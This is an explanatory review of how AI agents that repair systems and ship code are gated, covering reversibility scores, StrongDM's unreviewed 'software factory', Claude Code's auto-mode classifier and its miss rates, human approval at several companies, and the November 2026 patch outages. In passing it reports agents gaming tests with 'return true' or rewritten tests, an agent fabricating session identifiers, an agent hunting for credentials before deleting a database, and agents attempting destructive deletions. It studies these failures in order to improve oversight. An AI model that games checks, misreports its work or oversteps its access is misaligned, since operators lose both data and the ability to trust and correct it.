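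Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, also found that a short list of permitted actions prevents a lot of harm. His agents can use only seven kinds of action, each with a defined way to repeat or reverse it, and a small trusted program checks every plan. In simulation, these limits reduced the rate of harm from 77% to 4%. In tests on a running application, the rate was 0%, compared with 90% for unrestricted agents. Changing the numerical thresholds by 50% in either direction did not affect these rates, because the list kept harmful actions out.

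In GuardedAct, by contrast, the threshold matters a great deal. Cai and colleagues varied it from 0.3 to 0.9:

| Threshold for RC | Harm | Recovery | Actions sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | Below 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.70 | Below 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.9 | Below 2% | 65% | 80% |

Each extra human review prevents less harm as the threshold rises. If the harm rate is a share of actions, preventing one harmful action takes fewer than three extra reviews when the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.55, but at least seven or eight when it rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Recovery also falls by 17 points between 0.7 and 0.9, so a company could overwhelm its engineers and still leave more incidents unresolved.

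The recovery figures are hard to interpret because Cai and colleagues don't explain what the human reviewers did or how long they took. An average recovery time of 61 seconds leaves little time for an on-call engineer to wake up and read a proposal.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the table. Removing the gate reduced recovery by 14 to 20 points, which would put it at roughly 67% to 73%. Yet the highest recovery rate came from a very permissive gate, with a threshold of 0.3, that stopped just 5% of actions. For both to be true, stopping those actions would have to prevent failure in more than 20% of trials, which seems unlikely unless each trial involved many actions.

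### A gate that interrupts busy engineers less

GuardedAct uses the same threshold whether the on-call engineer is free or already handling several incidents. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the engineer's workload into account. The system can carry out one of 12 repairs, ask a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing.

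The system scores each repair on how many services it would affect, how likely a rollback is to fail, and how much five prediction models disagree about the outcome. Each score has its own limit, and the system rejects a repair that exceeds any of them. It therefore rejects a repair that would affect too many services even if the repair is easy to reverse, whereas GuardedAct can allow one.

In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. The standard procedure was to restart it, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The restart scored 0.59 for irreversibility, above the limit of 0.55, so the system rejected it. The system instead drained the service's connections, an action that scored 0.12, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

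If a repair passes these limits, the system then decides whether to act alone or ask a person, based on how busy the engineers are, how important the service is and how certain the diagnosis is. When engineers were at 50% of their maximum load, the system sent them 27.8% of decisions, compared with 37.1% for a version with a fixed threshold. At 80% load, it sent them 2.8%, compared with 7.2% for the fixed-threshold version.

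Engineers need some protection from constant interruptions, but their being busy doesn't make a repair safer. They are often busiest during a large outage, when the agent is more likely to face unfamiliar faults and a mistake could do more damage. The limits on individual repairs still apply then, but people see only a tenth as many decisions as at 50% load. Dai and colleagues don't report how the rate of failed repairs changes with load, so the harm from this reduced oversight is unknown.

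They do report what happens when a company changes its *safety budget*, the highest rate of failed or harmful repairs it is willing to accept:

| Safety budget | Repairs that failed or did harm | Incidents resolved | Decisions sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8% | 80.3% | 48.2% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 78.6% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 16.2% | 76.8% | 18.4% |

At the default budget of 10%, the system did better than a standard set of repair procedures, which had an 18.3% rate of failed or harmful repairs and resolved 76.1% of incidents. But the system exceeded both stricter budgets. Dai and colleagues describe the budget as a hard requirement, though they also say their method gives no formal guarantee. A company that wanted a rate of at most 5% would have to set the budget below 5% and measure the result.

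More human review was associated with more resolved incidents in Dai and colleagues' experiment, but with fewer in GuardedAct's. One reason is that Dai and colleagues count an incident as resolved if a person fixes it after the system asks for help. The benefit therefore depends on how well those people fix incidents, and the study simulated the past operators whose decisions trained the system.

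### Disagreement about what is reversible

All of these systems depend on someone having decided correctly which actions they can undo. Their designers reached quite different answers for similar repairs:

| Repair | Cai and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Bindschaedler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.25 for a database, 0.41 for the payment service | Safe to repeat |
| Drain | 0.20 | 0.88 | Reversed by restoring traffic |
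| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | No score given | Reversed by restoring the replaced version |

The operations aren't identical, and the scores measure slightly different things. Cai and colleagues score how easily someone can undo a kind of repair, while Dai and colleagues predict how likely a rollback is to succeed within a time limit. The choice of score still matters in practice. If draining a service is the only proposal, GuardedAct refers it to a person because it scores the action at 0.20, but with a score of 0.88 it would drain the service without asking.

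In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) offer a stricter definition, under which an agent can fully restore an earlier state only if it has a complete record of that state, it has permission to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log might satisfy only the first condition.

They used this approach to sort 536 agent tools into five classes. Of the 203 tools that do more than read data, they put 115 (57%) in the class for actions that are hardest to undo. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the others were more cautious. Sufi helped write the paper, so the check was not independent, but it suggests that people working from the same definitions can disagree about what is reversible.

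Sorting tools this way also didn't save people any work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule that required approval for every change. Most of those runs came from tests of office and customer service tasks, so the result might differ for agents that repair servers.

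A system also needs a policy for actions that nobody has classified. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unknown tool as irreversible, and STRATUS refuses any action that has no undo. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), instead treats an action as having no lasting effects if the system can't find another action that cancels it. The system pairs actions with others that cancel them, such as booking and cancelling a flight, and runs the cancelling actions in reverse order when a task fails. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error whenever a cancelling action is missing would block harmless actions such as printing text. But their rule would also treat deleting the only copy of a database as harmless, because no action can cancel it.

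### Wrong diagnoses, missing links and lasting damage

Real incidents can go wrong in ways that these experiments barely cover. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 research review, found that the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

**Wrong diagnoses.** Cai and colleagues assume that GuardedAct receives a diagnosis good enough to find the faulty service. They acknowledge that it could otherwise carry out a seemingly safe repair on the wrong service. Dai and colleagues tested the effect of wrong diagnoses by replacing some correct ones with random ones. With 10% of diagnoses wrong, the rate of failed or harmful repairs rose from 11.2% to 12.8%, and with 30% wrong it rose to 15.1%.

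An agent's real mistakes are often more convincing than random ones. For example, Claude repeatedly recommended adding servers when the real fault was a lost cache. Adding servers is easy to reverse and unlikely to disrupt other services, so a gate based on reversibility and blast radius would probably allow it. STRATUS would keep the change if the extra servers reduced the number of alerts.

GuardedAct also counts a service as healthy after it passes three checks ten seconds apart, but a program with a memory leak would easily pass them just after a restart.

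GuardedAct counts harm only to services on its dependency map. If the map is missing a link, the calculated blast radius leaves out the services behind that link, and a dangerous repair may look safe. In the AWS outage of October 2025, for example, a map that left out EC2's leases would have missed much of the damage.

The test systems are also small. Bindschaedler studied records of real traffic at the Chinese technology company Alibaba and found that restarting one service affects a median of eight services. One restart in a hundred affects at least 59, and the maximum was 177. GuardedAct's test system had 30 pods, and Dai and colleagues' had 41 services, so neither was large enough to show what happens after a restart that affects 59 or more services.

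None of GuardedAct's five faults damages stored data, and Dai and colleagues reset their test system completely before trying each repair. Production data can't be reset like this, because customers keep adding to it. Waghmare and Sufi give an example in which an agent creates a database table, someone else adds a row to it, and the agent then undoes its work by deleting the table. A check that compares the database before the agent started and after the undo would report a perfect rollback, even though the other person's row is gone.

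The same problem arises with files. In another test, Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after someone else had edited it, which erased that person's edits. A more careful method combined the two versions when the edits were in separate paragraphs and stopped when they overlapped. An agent that repairs configuration files could use this method to avoid erasing an engineer's emergency fix when it rolls back a change.

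*L3M*, a 2026 design for self-improving agents, has a separate category for actions where the software can restore the agent's own state but other people may already have seen the result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that suggests meeting times and then sends invitations. If the agent later discovers that the calendar data was out of date, it can easily go back and suggest new times, but the invitations have already gone out with the old ones.

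DART does not roll back a step if later work already depends on its result or if the step has effects that DART's rules don't allow it to reverse. In an audit of 47 attempted recoveries, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and the auditors found no unsafe rollbacks among those it allowed. People had to write the rules about dependencies and effects beforehand. DART can also respond only to failures it can observe, such as an error message or a timeout, so it wouldn't detect on its own that an agent had sent a wrong but valid invitation.

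## Shipping changes without a human reviewer: StrongDM and Claude Code

GuardedAct and similar systems send their riskier repairs to a person. Two companies have replaced the human reviewer with software in ordinary programming, where agents write changes that later go live. StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's systems, and one of its teams doesn't let humans write or review code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one model can approve or block another's actions before they happen.

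### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

Justin McCarthy, then StrongDM's chief technology officer, started a team with two engineers in July 2025. They call their system a "software factory". *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the team's two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it.

The agents didn't get far until the team added tests, and then the agents began taking shortcuts. A program that contains only the line `return true` can pass a narrowly written test without doing anything useful. An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code if the two are stored together.

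The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, which describe how someone would use the software from start to finish. For example, a new employee might ask for access to a shared folder, receive it, and lose it when they leave the company. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the examples that researchers keep out of a model's training to check that it hasn't just memorized the answers.

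A language model judges how each run through a scenario went, and the results give a score:

**satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs**

Suppose the factory runs 40 scenarios 25 times each, and the judge accepts 975 of the 1,000 runs, so satisfaction is 97.5%. The 25 failures might be spread over many scenarios, or they might be all 25 runs of the scenario in which a departing employee should lose access. The score is the same in both cases, but the second would be a serious hole in a security product. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing. That may rule out such a hole, but StrongDM doesn't explain what score counts as a pass.

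The agents also receive a sample of the results after each round. Over many rounds, they could overfit the code to scenarios they have never read, much as researchers can overfit to a holdout set by testing against it too often. The team would have to keep adding new scenarios to prevent this.

### Simulated copies of outside services

StrongDM's product manages access to other companies' services, which would limit or block anyone who ran thousands of tests an hour against them. So the team built working imitations of six services to test against, including the sign-in service Okta, the messaging service Slack and Google Drive. The team can also use the imitations to simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

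The software developer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025. His understanding, in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026), was that the engineers gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that behaved like the service. They aimed for full compatibility with the most popular public libraries for using the real service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each copy with the live service until they stop finding differences.

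That comparison can miss differences nobody thought to look for, and the real service may change afterward. Companies usually limit the damage from such gaps with staged rollouts and automatic rollback. McCarthy's account covers how the factory tests whether software works, but not how the software reaches customers.

### What people still decide

People at StrongDM decide what the software should do, which scenarios it has to handle and which constraints matter. StrongDM's *Factory* also reserves "systems-level correction" for them, which presumably means fixing the factory when it keeps producing bad code.

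People also decide when a task is ready to hand over to the agents. StrongDM's *Shift Work* explains that people still work with an agent step by step while an idea is taking shape. The agents work alone once the task is fully specified, for instance by a formal internet standard with its own tests, or by an old Java program that the team wants rewritten in Python.

A description of what software does can leave out a lot. StrongDM notes that a few sentences could describe a copy of Instagram, although most of the difficulty lies in speed, reliability and security. Security is especially hard to cover with scenarios. A scenario in which an authorized employee gets access doesn't show that the software blocks everyone else, so someone has to think of the ways an outsider might try to get in. Whoever chooses the scenarios therefore takes on much of the reviewer's responsibility before the code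 exists.

### The case for testing instead of reading

A reviewer who reads code often learns little about how it will behave. A test that runs for long enough can expose a memory leak that the web shop's reviewer would have missed. Automated scenarios can also run again after every change, which would tire a human reviewer. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which he calls expensive but highly effective.

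*The Software Dark Factory*, from Mechanical Orchard, a company that modernizes old programs, argues that removing both the human author and the human reviewer is safe if you know what you want and how to prove you got it. Modernizing an old program comes close to meeting that condition. Engineers can give the old and new versions the same input and compare the output, so the correct answers come from the old program rather than from an agent. The case is weaker for new software, because someone first has to work out what the correct answers are.

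### When the builder and the tester make the same mistake

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same kind of technology both writes the software and decides whether it works. A human tester is useful partly because they make different assumptions from the code's author. A model that does both jobs may miss its own mistakes.

If 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault and the judge misses 10% of them, two faults get through. If the judge shares the misunderstanding behind half of the faults and misses all of those, plus 10% of the rest, eleven get through. Running more scenarios might catch the one fault that didn't come from the shared misunderstanding, but the other ten would keep passing.

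For example, agents might misread Okta's documentation on what happens to a suspended user who is still signed in. They could build the same mistake into both the product and the copy of Okta, and every scenario would pass. Comparing the copy with the real Okta could expose the mistake, because the real Okta's behavior doesn't depend on how the agents read its documentation. It would not catch a mistake about what StrongDM's customers need. Microsoft's verification agent has a similar weakness, and so do human colleagues who learned the same wrong thing about a system.

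McCarthy doesn't report how many faults reached customers, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters. Stanford Law School adds that when a program that no one has read fails, nobody may know how to fix it. It is also unclear whether the engineers, the model's developer or the seller should be held responsible for the failure.

The method may also be too expensive for many companies. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer each day on AI models. Willison estimates that this comes to about $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price. According to Sched, a conference website, McCarthy has since founded a company, Diffusion, to build software factories for "high-consequence settings".

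### Claude Code's second model

Claude Code originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But many had stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

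In *auto mode*, a model called a classifier decides instead. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans on August 14, 2026. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For riskier actions, the classifier looks at the user's requests and the action Claude is about to take. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

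Hiding this information means that when Claude tries to delete a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked the name up or invented it.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking. It reasons about the case at length and decides again only if that first decision is to block. Its default rules cover actions such as deploying to production, turning off logging and mass-deleting cloud storage. A vague request doesn't count as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, so the classifier should stop Claude from deleting the shared ones.

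Anthropic also wants it to block an agent that gets a login error and starts searching files for other credentials. PocketOS's agent did much the same before deleting the company's database, so a check like this could have stopped the agent before it had a usable token.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no one to ask, it stops. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 pods and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs.

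Auto mode removes approval of individual commands, but a company can still review the finished change. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, agents working in auto mode produce pull requests that engineers then review.

### Wrong blocks and missed actions

Anthropic has published several error rates, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a separate stress test with much worse results:

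| Test of auto mode | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 0.4% | Not measured |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Not measured | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Not measured | 5.7% |
| 1,053 trials with one dangerous command each | Not measured | 11% |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Not measured | 7% |
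| Stress test of 253 actions | 19.8% | 81.0% |

The 17% amounts to about nine misses, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The rate also reflects a choice to reduce interruptions. The quick first decision alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second decision cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

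The stress test used 128 constructed scenarios that varied in blast radius and risk, while Anthropic took its 52 cases from real sessions. Miss rates depend heavily on which actions the testers choose, so a company can't assume that any of these figures applies to its own production systems.

Anthropic also used the 1,053 trials to compare auto mode with people. It hired professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

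The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, though, and engineers might read commands more carefully when their own production database is at risk.

Anthropic's data from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. The attacks worked only 0.09% of the time without it, so auto mode had little room to improve the result.

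### Expected misses in 10,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 actions a month to a check like this, and 20 of them are dangerous. The number 20 is an assumption, but the miss rates are the published ones:

| Check | Miss rate | Expected misses out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers in Anthropic's trial | 86.4% | 17.3 |
| Auto mode in the stress test | 81.0% | 16.2 |
| Auto mode on 52 real actions | 17% | 3.4 |
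| Auto mode in Anthropic's trial | 11% | 2.2 |

At a 17% miss rate, the chance of catching all 20 dangerous actions is 0.83²⁰, or about 2%. The company should expect some to get through every month, and needs permissions and backups that limit the damage.

Auto mode would also block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions, along with 16.6 of the dangerous ones, so about seven in ten blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if a session has 25 harmless actions to check, a 0.4% error rate gives a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong block, so Gusto's figure could come almost entirely from mistakes.

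Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its trial suggests that people review better when they haven't already answered 50 other prompts, so auto mode may help most by leaving them fewer decisions to make.

### How many companies have removed the reviewer?

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. It asked 140 people whether their organizations let production changes go out on the strength of automated evaluations alone:

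| Answer | All 140 respondents | Those whose organizations deploy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it for some low-risk agents or changes | 27% | 32% |
| Building toward it within 12 months | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review | 35% | 42% |
| Don't deploy autonomous agents | 16% | Not applicable |
| Unsure | 2% | About 2% |

Among organizations that deploy agents, the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The share already allowing unreviewed changes or building toward them fell from 75% to 56%. August's respondents included more people with the final say on buying AI, but the latter share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%.

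VentureBeat calls the rise to 42% statistically significant. But the respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and a different group answered each month. The comparison also looks doubtful because the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled in the same month, from 31% to 59%. Companies rarely adopt tools that fast, so the change may reflect who answered in August. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in June about two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed unreviewed deployment or were building toward it. The three surveys don't show a steady trend.

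Spending plans hardly changed either. In August, 30% expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, compared with 31% in July.

Of the August respondents whose organizations test before release, 61% had seen an AI agent or feature pass those tests and then cause a failure that reached customers in the past year. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a product works. But a company with one failure counts the same as a company with 50, and the failures were in AI products, so they may have nothing to do with changes that agents made. The result also includes no comparable figure for releases that a person had reviewed.

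Such failures don't necessarily make companies more cautious. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* describes the July respondents who had experienced one as the most likely to remove people from the process. They may have had more failures because they used agents more.

Project records show that human review declined over the summer. Amplifying counted agents' pull requests accepted by projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. From mid-July to mid-August, 54.5% of 268 such changes in the more established projects had no human reviewer. In an earlier count, from May to early June, Amplifying had found 44.3% of 230. These projects are public and may have different rules from the companies VentureBeat surveyed, and accepting a change doesn't always mean deploying it.

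### Unreviewed changes and production incidents

Faros sells software that measures engineering work, and it has records from 22,000 developers over two years. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. From the low-use to the high-use quarters, pull requests merged without review by a person or an agent rose by 31.3%. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%.

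The 31.3% is a relative increase, and Faros doesn't give the starting level. If 10% of changes had gone unreviewed before, the new share would be about 13%.

The two incident figures are also hard to reconcile. If incidents rose by 57.9% while incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros found that developers merged 16.2% more pull requests. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36%. The figures may come from different groups of companies, because not every company records every measure. *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, a post about the same data, adds that one pull request can be linked to several incidents, and that some incidents are unrelated to the latest change.

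Even if the figures are right, they don't show that skipping review caused the incidents. The average pull request also grew by 51.3%, and Faros hasn't checked whether that explains the incidents. Teams may have changed in other ways as they used more AI, such as taking on harder projects or recording incidents more carefully. Faros blames the quality of the code submitted for review, and argues against simply adding reviewers. Agents working alone opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the data provides little evidence about them.

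New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) surveyed 200 US technology managers and executives whose organizations use AI to write software. 62% said their teams often or always trusted AI-written code enough to ship it without checking every line. Production incidents had increased over the past year at 78% of the organizations. Yet 94% of respondents rated AI code above human code when they reviewed it, which supports StrongDM's view that reading code is a poor way to judge it.

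New Relic suggests that unchecked code is driving the incidents, but it doesn't report whether teams that skipped the checks had more incidents. Since 78% reported more incidents and 62% often skipped the checks, at least 16% of the organizations had more incidents without often skipping the checks. The answers are managers' impressions, and New Relic sells monitoring software, which it recommends as the remedy.

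A company could test the effect of human review by randomly sending half of its low-risk changes to a person and half to automated checks alone, then comparing the incidents that follow. Random assignment would keep harder projects or larger pull requests from ending up mostly in one group.

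## Human approval before deployment: where it helped and where it failed

Many teams let agents do nearly all the work on a change but still require a person to approve it before deployment. The approval prevents harm only if the person notices something the agents missed, which takes knowledge and time. Teams at Disney, Tencent and LaunchDarkly have described what their approvers see and decide. In November 2026, when AI tools were finding security flaws faster than people could test the fixes, patching disrupted a classified network at the US National Security Agency and reportedly also disrupted several large banks.

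### Named owners at Disney

A recommender system chooses which films and shows a streaming service recommends to each viewer. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes agents built at Disney that look for viewers the recommender has served badly, suggest a cause and write code to fix it. In runs on two streaming services, a language model judged about 198,000 viewing sessions and flagged about 23,000 as bad. The agents then sorted and investigated the flagged sessions.

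The agents have read-only access to production data. They edit a separate copy of the code and finish by opening a pull request. An engineer sees the proposed code, the suspected cause and the sessions that support it, and can accept or dismiss the change. A named person answers for every change that ships, including any that break the service, so they have a reason to check the evidence first.

The evidence an agent cites needs checking. In an early run, an agent cited 904 session identifiers that it had made up and attached the names of real collections of shows, which made them look plausible. An engineer who read only the summary could easily have believed it. Software now removes any identifier that was not in the agent's input and checks proposed code for references to files that don't exist. Engineers still have to judge whether the suspected cause is right.

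Reviewers may not be able to tell whether a change will work by reading it. The agents proposed two fixes for the most common complaint, recommendations in the wrong genre. Kim and colleagues write that an engineer would have tried the same two fixes first, so a reviewer would probably have approved them. The team tested both on recorded data before showing them to any viewer. Neither improved the rankings for the 1,911 sessions with that complaint, and the overall measurements stayed within 0.1% of the existing version's. These results kept both fixes out of a live experiment.

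There is little evidence yet of how much the engineers' approval helps. Other language models scored the agents' output, and a planned human audit of the diagnoses has not yet been completed. After several rounds of improvement, the code suggestions for both services still failed one of four quality criteria. Those criteria include addressing the suspected cause and making no destructive changes, so the suggestions that engineers review may still contain serious faults.

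### Plans and rules the agent can't see

*RecSys Factory* (2026) describes agents that help run recommender systems for three businesses at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Ao, Fang and Xu kept an approval step for two reasons. Some of the agents' diagnoses made sense on the available evidence but broke business rules that the agents could not see. Operators also made decisions for unwritten reasons, such as an upcoming marketing campaign or a regulatory freeze.

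These are better reasons to require approval than a general hope that people will catch mistakes. If a campaign starts on Friday and nobody has recorded it anywhere the agent can look, even a more capable model won't find it, but the operator might know about it from a meeting.

When a training job fails, an agent reads up to four kilobytes from each of two logs and sends the operator a card in the company's chat program. The card shows the suspected cause, the settings the agent wants to change, and how many times the job has run. The operator can approve the change, reject it, or upload different settings. If the agent's confidence is below 0.4, the card disables approval and the operator has to write the new settings. The card doesn't list business rules or planned campaigns, so the operator has to remember them.

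Ao and colleagues give no examples or counts for either reason. Their evidence about the cards comes from an eight-day pilot with 16 runs and two test accounts. Nine runs finished, three failed during training, three stopped before training because of problems with the input data, and one was still waiting for someone to answer its card when the pilot ended. Sixteen runs are too few to tell whether approval prevents harm, but the unanswered card shows how it causes delay.

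Ao and colleagues also had the impression that campaign managers treated the agent's suggestion as authoritative, while engineers treated it as a tentative draft to edit. If that holds more widely, the people most likely to know about a campaign are also the least likely to question the suggested settings.

The platform logged 31 failed training runs in 78 days. If each run had produced a card, operators would have answered one about every two and a half days, with plenty of time to consider each one.

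Sometimes the agent had information that the operator lacked. One Tencent team adjusts weights that move items up or down on a page, and made about 920 changes in 30 days. By comparing the configured weights with the actual rankings, the agent found that one item's effective weight was 1/67 of its setting, because a separate traffic-limiting system had reduced it. If an operator had raised that setting from 0.45 to 0.80, the effective weight would have risen only from about 0.007 to 0.012. A colleague could have reviewed the change carefully and approved it without learning that it would have almost no effect.

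### From alert to pull request at LaunchDarkly

LaunchDarkly sells software for controlling releases. Its *Stories from the Factory Floor*, published in September 2026, describes how one of the company's teams uses three agents to handle alerts. A triage agent investigates each alert and, if it is at least moderately confident that the fault is real, writes a repair plan. A validator agent checks the plan against the original alert and can approve it, rewrite it, or reject it and pass the problem to a person. An implementation agent then makes the change, opens a pull request and asks the on-call engineer to review it.

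Approval in this system protects against harmful repairs much better than against missed faults. The engineer sees the new code and a link to the ticket behind it, then decides whether to accept the change. Engineers no longer have to investigate every alert, which used to interrupt the team constantly. But if the triage agent wrongly dismisses a real fault, there is no pull request to review. Someone could still catch the mistake by reading the summary the agent posts of its investigation.

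In LaunchDarkly's system, the validator agent's approval could make the engineer less careful. This is risky because two agents can share a misunderstanding, as StrongDM's builder and judge might. The evidence for LaunchDarkly's system is one engineer's account of their own team's work.

### The patch outages of November 2026

People approving security patches had far more to review than Tencent's operators did. In April 2026, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank leaders to an urgent meeting about the security risks of Anthropic's model Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Forlini notes that by October, Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed.

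On Monday, November 16, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions involving other banks. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. A defense official told the Associated Press that NSANet, which NSA employees use for classified information, was offline on Tuesday (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). People familiar with the network said it appeared to be working again by Friday (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

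The NSA acknowledged a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important systems had kept working. It did not mention patches or AI in its statement, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to the patching of PHP, a programming language used to run websites. Other sources cited in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* gave the same cause. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* that security officials told a House committee the month's disruptions came from routine maintenance and patching, not cyberattacks.

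The evidence about the banks is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Fortune that botched patches for flaws found by AI were linked to both the NSA's outages and the "banking outages". Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, repeats this account but qualifies it with "reportedly". Warner's office and the Sun's sources may have relied on the same briefings, so their accounts aren't necessarily independent.

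Chase itself blamed an internal software bug, according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026). A faulty patch can introduce a bug, so both explanations could be true, but the bank did not mention a patch in its account.

| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance disrupted NSA systems | NSA | Confirmed |
| That maintenance involved PHP patches | Clayton and unnamed sources | Confirmed by a named official |
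| A software bug disrupted Chase | Chase | Confirmed by the bank |
| Faulty patches disrupted the large banks | Warner's spokesperson and unnamed sources | Reported |
| An AI agent installed the faulty patches | None of these sources | No public evidence |

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages. *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Warner did not blame rogue AI but wants a law that would make companies disclose AI vulnerabilities. Liz Fong-Jones, of the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were ordinary *cascading failures*, in which one fault overloads the next system, and had nothing to do with AI-written code.

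Outages may not have been unusually frequent. Downdetector, which collects complaints about online services, received nearly six million US reports in the week to November 16, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with the usual five. Its data doesn't show what caused the outages, and people with access to a classified network are unlikely to report that network's faults to Downdetector.

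### What the approver could see

Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that whoever approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". This is a plausible explanation of how an approved patch can cause an outage, but Shah was commenting from outside, so it isn't evidence of what anyone at the NSA or the banks saw on their screen.

Suppose a security tool finds a flaw in the version of PHP that the web shop uses and recommends an update. The approver sees the version number, a description of the flaw and a severity rating, all of them correct. But another team's ten-year-old invoicing program relies on something the update removes. The security tool didn't examine that program, so its recommendation doesn't mention the danger. The approver agrees to the update, and the shop stops sending invoices.

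Old systems make this more likely, because the people who understood the connections may have left. In *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, Tangermann (2026) quotes Mullin, who blamed the outages on new technology running on top of "really old computer systems". In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade old systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

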